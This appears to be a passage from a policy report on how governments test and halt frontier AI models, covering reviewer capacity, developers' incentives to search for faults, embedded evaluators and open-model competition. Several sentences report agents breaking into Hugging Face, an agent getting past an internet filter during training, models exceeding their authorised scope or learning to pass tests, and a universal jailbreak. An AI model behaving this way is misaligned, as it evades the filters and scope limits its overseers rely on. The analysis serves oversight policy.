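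Fees could pay for most of this. The staff cost in the example, $1.3 million to $1.75 million per model, is well below the FDA's fee for one drug and a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a frontier model. The FDA waives the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI law could do the same. Congress would have to authorise the fees, and a testing body funded by a handful of companies might hesitate to offend them. Charging every developer a fixed fee regardless of the result would reduce that risk.

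Governments could also reserve full reviews for large jumps in capability. Epoch counted 17 changes of lead in 28 months, or about seven a year. If only the models that took the lead had needed a 30-day review, an average of 0.6 models would have been under review at once. On the same assumptions, that would take about ten reviewers, which even CAISI could manage.

A model can be dangerous without being the most capable available. The open-weight model GLM 5.3, which was not the most capable, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Misbehaviour follows capability even less closely. Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's supply-chain test, but a later update could just as easily raise the rate. A government that reviewed only models with large gains in capability would still need a short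 automated test of behaviour for every new version, and the power to call in a full team when the result changed.

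## Why developers cooperate or hold back

Even a testing centre with enough staff needs developers to hand over their unreleased models. The leading companies have done this unevenly since 2023. Some have also held back models voluntarily, and several are now asking for governments to have the power to stop a release.

### Promises kept and broken

Nine AI companies joined the voluntary testing agreement at Bletchley in November 2023, according to TIME. Nobody published the detailed terms, so it was hard to say later who had broken them. The British government said that its new institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", as Pinsent Masons reported.

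Companies still hesitated. By February 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing UK AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a news item on a Financial Times report. That spring Politico reported that the November promises had fallen through. Summarizing the story in its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models before release and that only Google DeepMind had. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not meet separate requirements in every country. In May UK AISI gave a more positive account, saying it had tested one model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

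Cooperation improved in the summer of 2024, when Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. By November, the institute had tested 16 models, some of them already on sale (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*).

In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to report publicly on their models' risks and to disclose whether governments had taken part in testing. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The signatories included Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai.

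The best-known dispute over these promises concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document summarising the developer's safety tests. It published one 22 days later with only a brief section on safety, and added more detail on 28 April, according to TIME. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model. But Google had given the institute access only after the release, too late for the results to affect the decision to release it. UK AISI had received earlier generations of Gemini (Fortune, 2025).

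Other companies also disclosed less than critics expected. Nolan describes Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as thin as Google's. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one the next month. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". It did give outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). A company that decides for itself which models count as frontier can keep a promise and still release an important model without outside tests.

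Developers also choose which government bodies to trust with their models. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The New York Times. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would issue shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, reportedly did not have it (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). According to the same article, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration before launch.

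After the June shutdown of Anthropic's two models, a developer that did not cooperate risked an export licence requirement as well as bad publicity. OpenAI later limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked. Meta had no agreement with CAISI in late June but signed the White House accord in September. The accord has no Chinese signatories.

### When it pays to look for a fault

Besides handing over models, developers can cooperate by searching for misalignment themselves. Officials depend on them for this because developers have the training data, the staff and the earlier versions. The following calculation uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, to illustrate when a developer that cared only about money would search.

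Suppose a round of testing costs *c* and finds a fault with probability *q*. If the developer finds a fault, it delays the release to repair it, which costs *D*. If the fault stays in the model, there is a chance *r* that it causes harm costing the developer *H*. There is also a chance *d* that the authorities catch the developer ignoring or concealing the fault and impose a penalty *F*. The expected gain from a round of testing is

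*q*(*rH* + *dF* − *D*) − *c*

which is positive only if

*rH* + *dF* > *D* + *c*/*q*.

The left side is the expected cost of leaving a fault in place. The right side is the cost of the delay plus the cost of searching, which rises as faults become harder to find. In every row of the table, *r* is 0.1, *H* is 500 and *c* is 1. The chance of finding a fault is 0.1 except in the last row. A 30-day delay costs 100, and other delays cost the same per day.

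| Situation | Cost of leaving the fault | Cost of looking | Does the developer look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 30-day delay | 50 | 110 | No |
| Penalty of 200 with a 50% chance of being caught, 30-day delay | 150 | 110 | Yes |
| Same penalty, 90-day halt | 150 | 310 | No |
| No penalty, 10-day delay | 50 | 43 | Yes |
| Same penalty, 30-day delay, fault ten times harder to find | 150 | 200 | No |

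The threat of a long halt can discourage developers from looking for faults, so officials learn less. With the penalty in the table, the developer stops looking once it expects a finding to delay it by more than 42 days. If it expected a 90-day halt, a penalty of 200 would be too small to keep it looking, even if the authorities were certain to catch it. Officials may still need long halts for the worst cases, but they will get more evidence if an honest report of an ordinary fault leads to a short delay. Competition authorities similarly cut or cancel the fines of cartel members who confess first.

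A fast review lowers the cost of delay. When that cost is only 33, the developer looks for faults without any threat of punishment. But testers then have less time to learn whether a repair has worked, so a fast review helps only if they can start early.

Even when tests are compulsory, the developer decides how hard to try, and it could run cheap tests that almost never find anything. Outside testers can counter this by raising the chance of detection. With a penalty of 200 and a 30-day delay, that chance has to exceed 30% before the developer tests properly, and an understaffed testing body may never reach that level. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of a framework proposed that June, concluding that its testing requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Under the framework, CAISI would test every frontier model but could not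 block one, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

The penalty also has to apply when a developer fails to look for faults. If a law punishes only hiding known faults, a developer can avoid the penalty by not looking, and the comparison returns to 50 against 110. Most American state fines are too small to change this. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would add at most 1 to the 50. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it requires developers to evaluate their models, so failing to look can be a breach. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. A 50% chance of paying it would make looking worthwhile even before counting a 90-day halt.

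In the invented case, the developer has to decide again how to test the model after retraining it. Repeating the old tests is cheap, but they are unlikely to find a fault if the model has learned to pass them. New tests would cost more and might reveal a problem that delays the release. A developer that cared only about money would repeat the old tests.

Real companies have other reasons to search. A model that lies about its work annoys paying customers, and safety researchers may resign if managers ignore them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published unflattering findings that no law required them to publish. But *H* counts only the harm that falls on the developer. If the same fault would do a further 2,000 of harm to other people, the expected harm to everyone would be 250, and society would want the search even when the developer did not. Nobody can measure *r* for a new kind of fault,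 and a company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that *r* is small.

### Developers that stopped on their own

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks.

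OpenAI went further the next month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

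The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real parallel to the invented case. The developer's own tests found misbehaviour in the unreleased model, and the developer gave up its release date without being ordered to. This is good evidence that a company can afford to halt a model for misalignment, and that the kind of evidence UK AISI collects can persuade managers to do so.

OpenAI's voluntary pause is weak evidence that governments can leave the decision to companies. OpenAI acted after a summer of public incidents, while American and European officials were asking it questions, so the prospect of state action may have influenced it. It also set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, and could decide alone when a successor met that standard. By 1 December UK AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but these covered hacking and could not show the public whether the fault in GPT-6.1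 had been fixed. A law would need to restrain the companies that see the same fault and go ahead, and a competitor's voluntary pause does not stop them.

Courts may soon give developers another reason not to carry on. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

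### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test a nearly finished model come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and that they learn little about a company's monitoring or how its staff respond to alarms.

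In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations said evaluators should control what they publish, disclose how much access they had, and have no other significant business with the company. They also said evaluators' pay should not depend on their findings. Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles, which included time to fix problems before an evaluator made them public (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

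| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The risks of its models | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Safety practices inside the company | Anthropic pays; the two companies already run a joint business group |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during its largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
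| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of its alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

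Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's choice of Accenture fits poorly with the open letter, because the two companies have other business together.

OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. None of its evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, which produced the report, that no standards existed yet for this work and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

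Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired him and two colleagues in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. He and one of the others believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. But his point about access is supported by Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its own access and calls it "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with inviting credible evaluators when nobody could compel it to, but still concludes that it has not met the September promise.

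The agreements contain some protection against a whitewash. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

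Embedded evaluators make it more likely that someone finds a fault, but they help governments less. Neither company has said that officials will receive the full reports, and Transluce's agreement keeps its results on internal models from the public, even though stopping a model could achieve the most at that stage. The evaluators cannot stop a model, and each needs the company's consent to return. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had similar limits, because the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

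### Why companies ask for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained in June 2026 why Anthropic had changed its position. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed laws would probably have missed them, so Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He thinks the hacking skills of Mythos Preview have since settled the matter, and that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft and block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. The tests he proposes would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

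Companies also have commercial reasons to want this. A developer that voluntarily delays a release can lose customers to rivals that keep selling, and it would lose fewer if a law made every developer with a similar fault wait. In the calculation, if that cut the cost of a 30-day delay from 100 to 50, the expected penalty needed to make a developer look for faults would fall from 60 to 10. After June, Anthropic also had good reason to prefer a statute with published criteria to another letter that took effect the same evening. According to CEPA, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have supported American bodies to set standards, a milder request than a power to block releases.

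People have suspected AI companies of writing rules to suit themselves since Altman called for licences in 2023. By April 2026 Altman was raising the same suspicion about a rival. In remarks on Mythos quoted by Transformer, he said "fear-based marketing" was an effective way to justify leaving control of AI to a few supposedly trustworthy people. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that under Anthropic's draft bill, AI companies might pay the evaluators who judge them.

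The charge is partly fair, because the draft's high threshold would leave almost every decision about misalignment with the developer, including what to do about Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. But parts of Anthropic's proposals would restrict the company, including a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which The Decoder describes as a way to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. A developer that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have little reason to give up that choice. Legislators can use a company's technical knowledge and still set the threshold themselves, since it determines how often the law will inconvenience the companies that proposed it.

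### Competition from models outside the system

Every halt so far has applied to models that run on their developers' servers. Customers who lose one can move to a model whose weights anyone can download. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads. OpenRouter attracts people looking for cheap models, so its figures overstate the Chinese share of all AI use, but they show that many developers already know how to switch.

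This competition makes a halt more expensive for the developer. If customers who left never returned, the cost of a 30-day delay in the calculation might rise from 100 to 150. Looking would then cost 160 and not looking 150, so the developer would stop looking even with the penalty. Competition also gives politicians a reason to hesitate. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies and the economies that relied on them.

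The best open models trail the best closed ones, which limits how many customers would switch to a Chinese model during a halt. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. A customer who needed the most capable model during a six-week halt would do better to move to another American company, which could be subject to the same law. Chinese models are more attractive for ordinary work, where an older and cheaper model is good enough. According to the National Law Review, companies that switch to one take on other legal risks, particularly if they are subject to American export controls. Few companies can avoid both countries, because the United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used to develop frontier models.

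Once an open model is published, no government can recall it by ordering a halt. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks if applied at the right chokepoints.

How much this weakens a halt depends on the reason for it. If a government stops a closed model because it is good at hacking, the benefit lasts only until an open model is equally good at it, which on CAISI's estimates might take six to eight months. Defenders could use that time to repair their software. A halt for misalignment, such as a model deceiving its supervisors, protects the people and research that would have depended on that model, whatever other models can do. But customers who move to an open model take on that model's faults, and perhaps no authority has tested for them.
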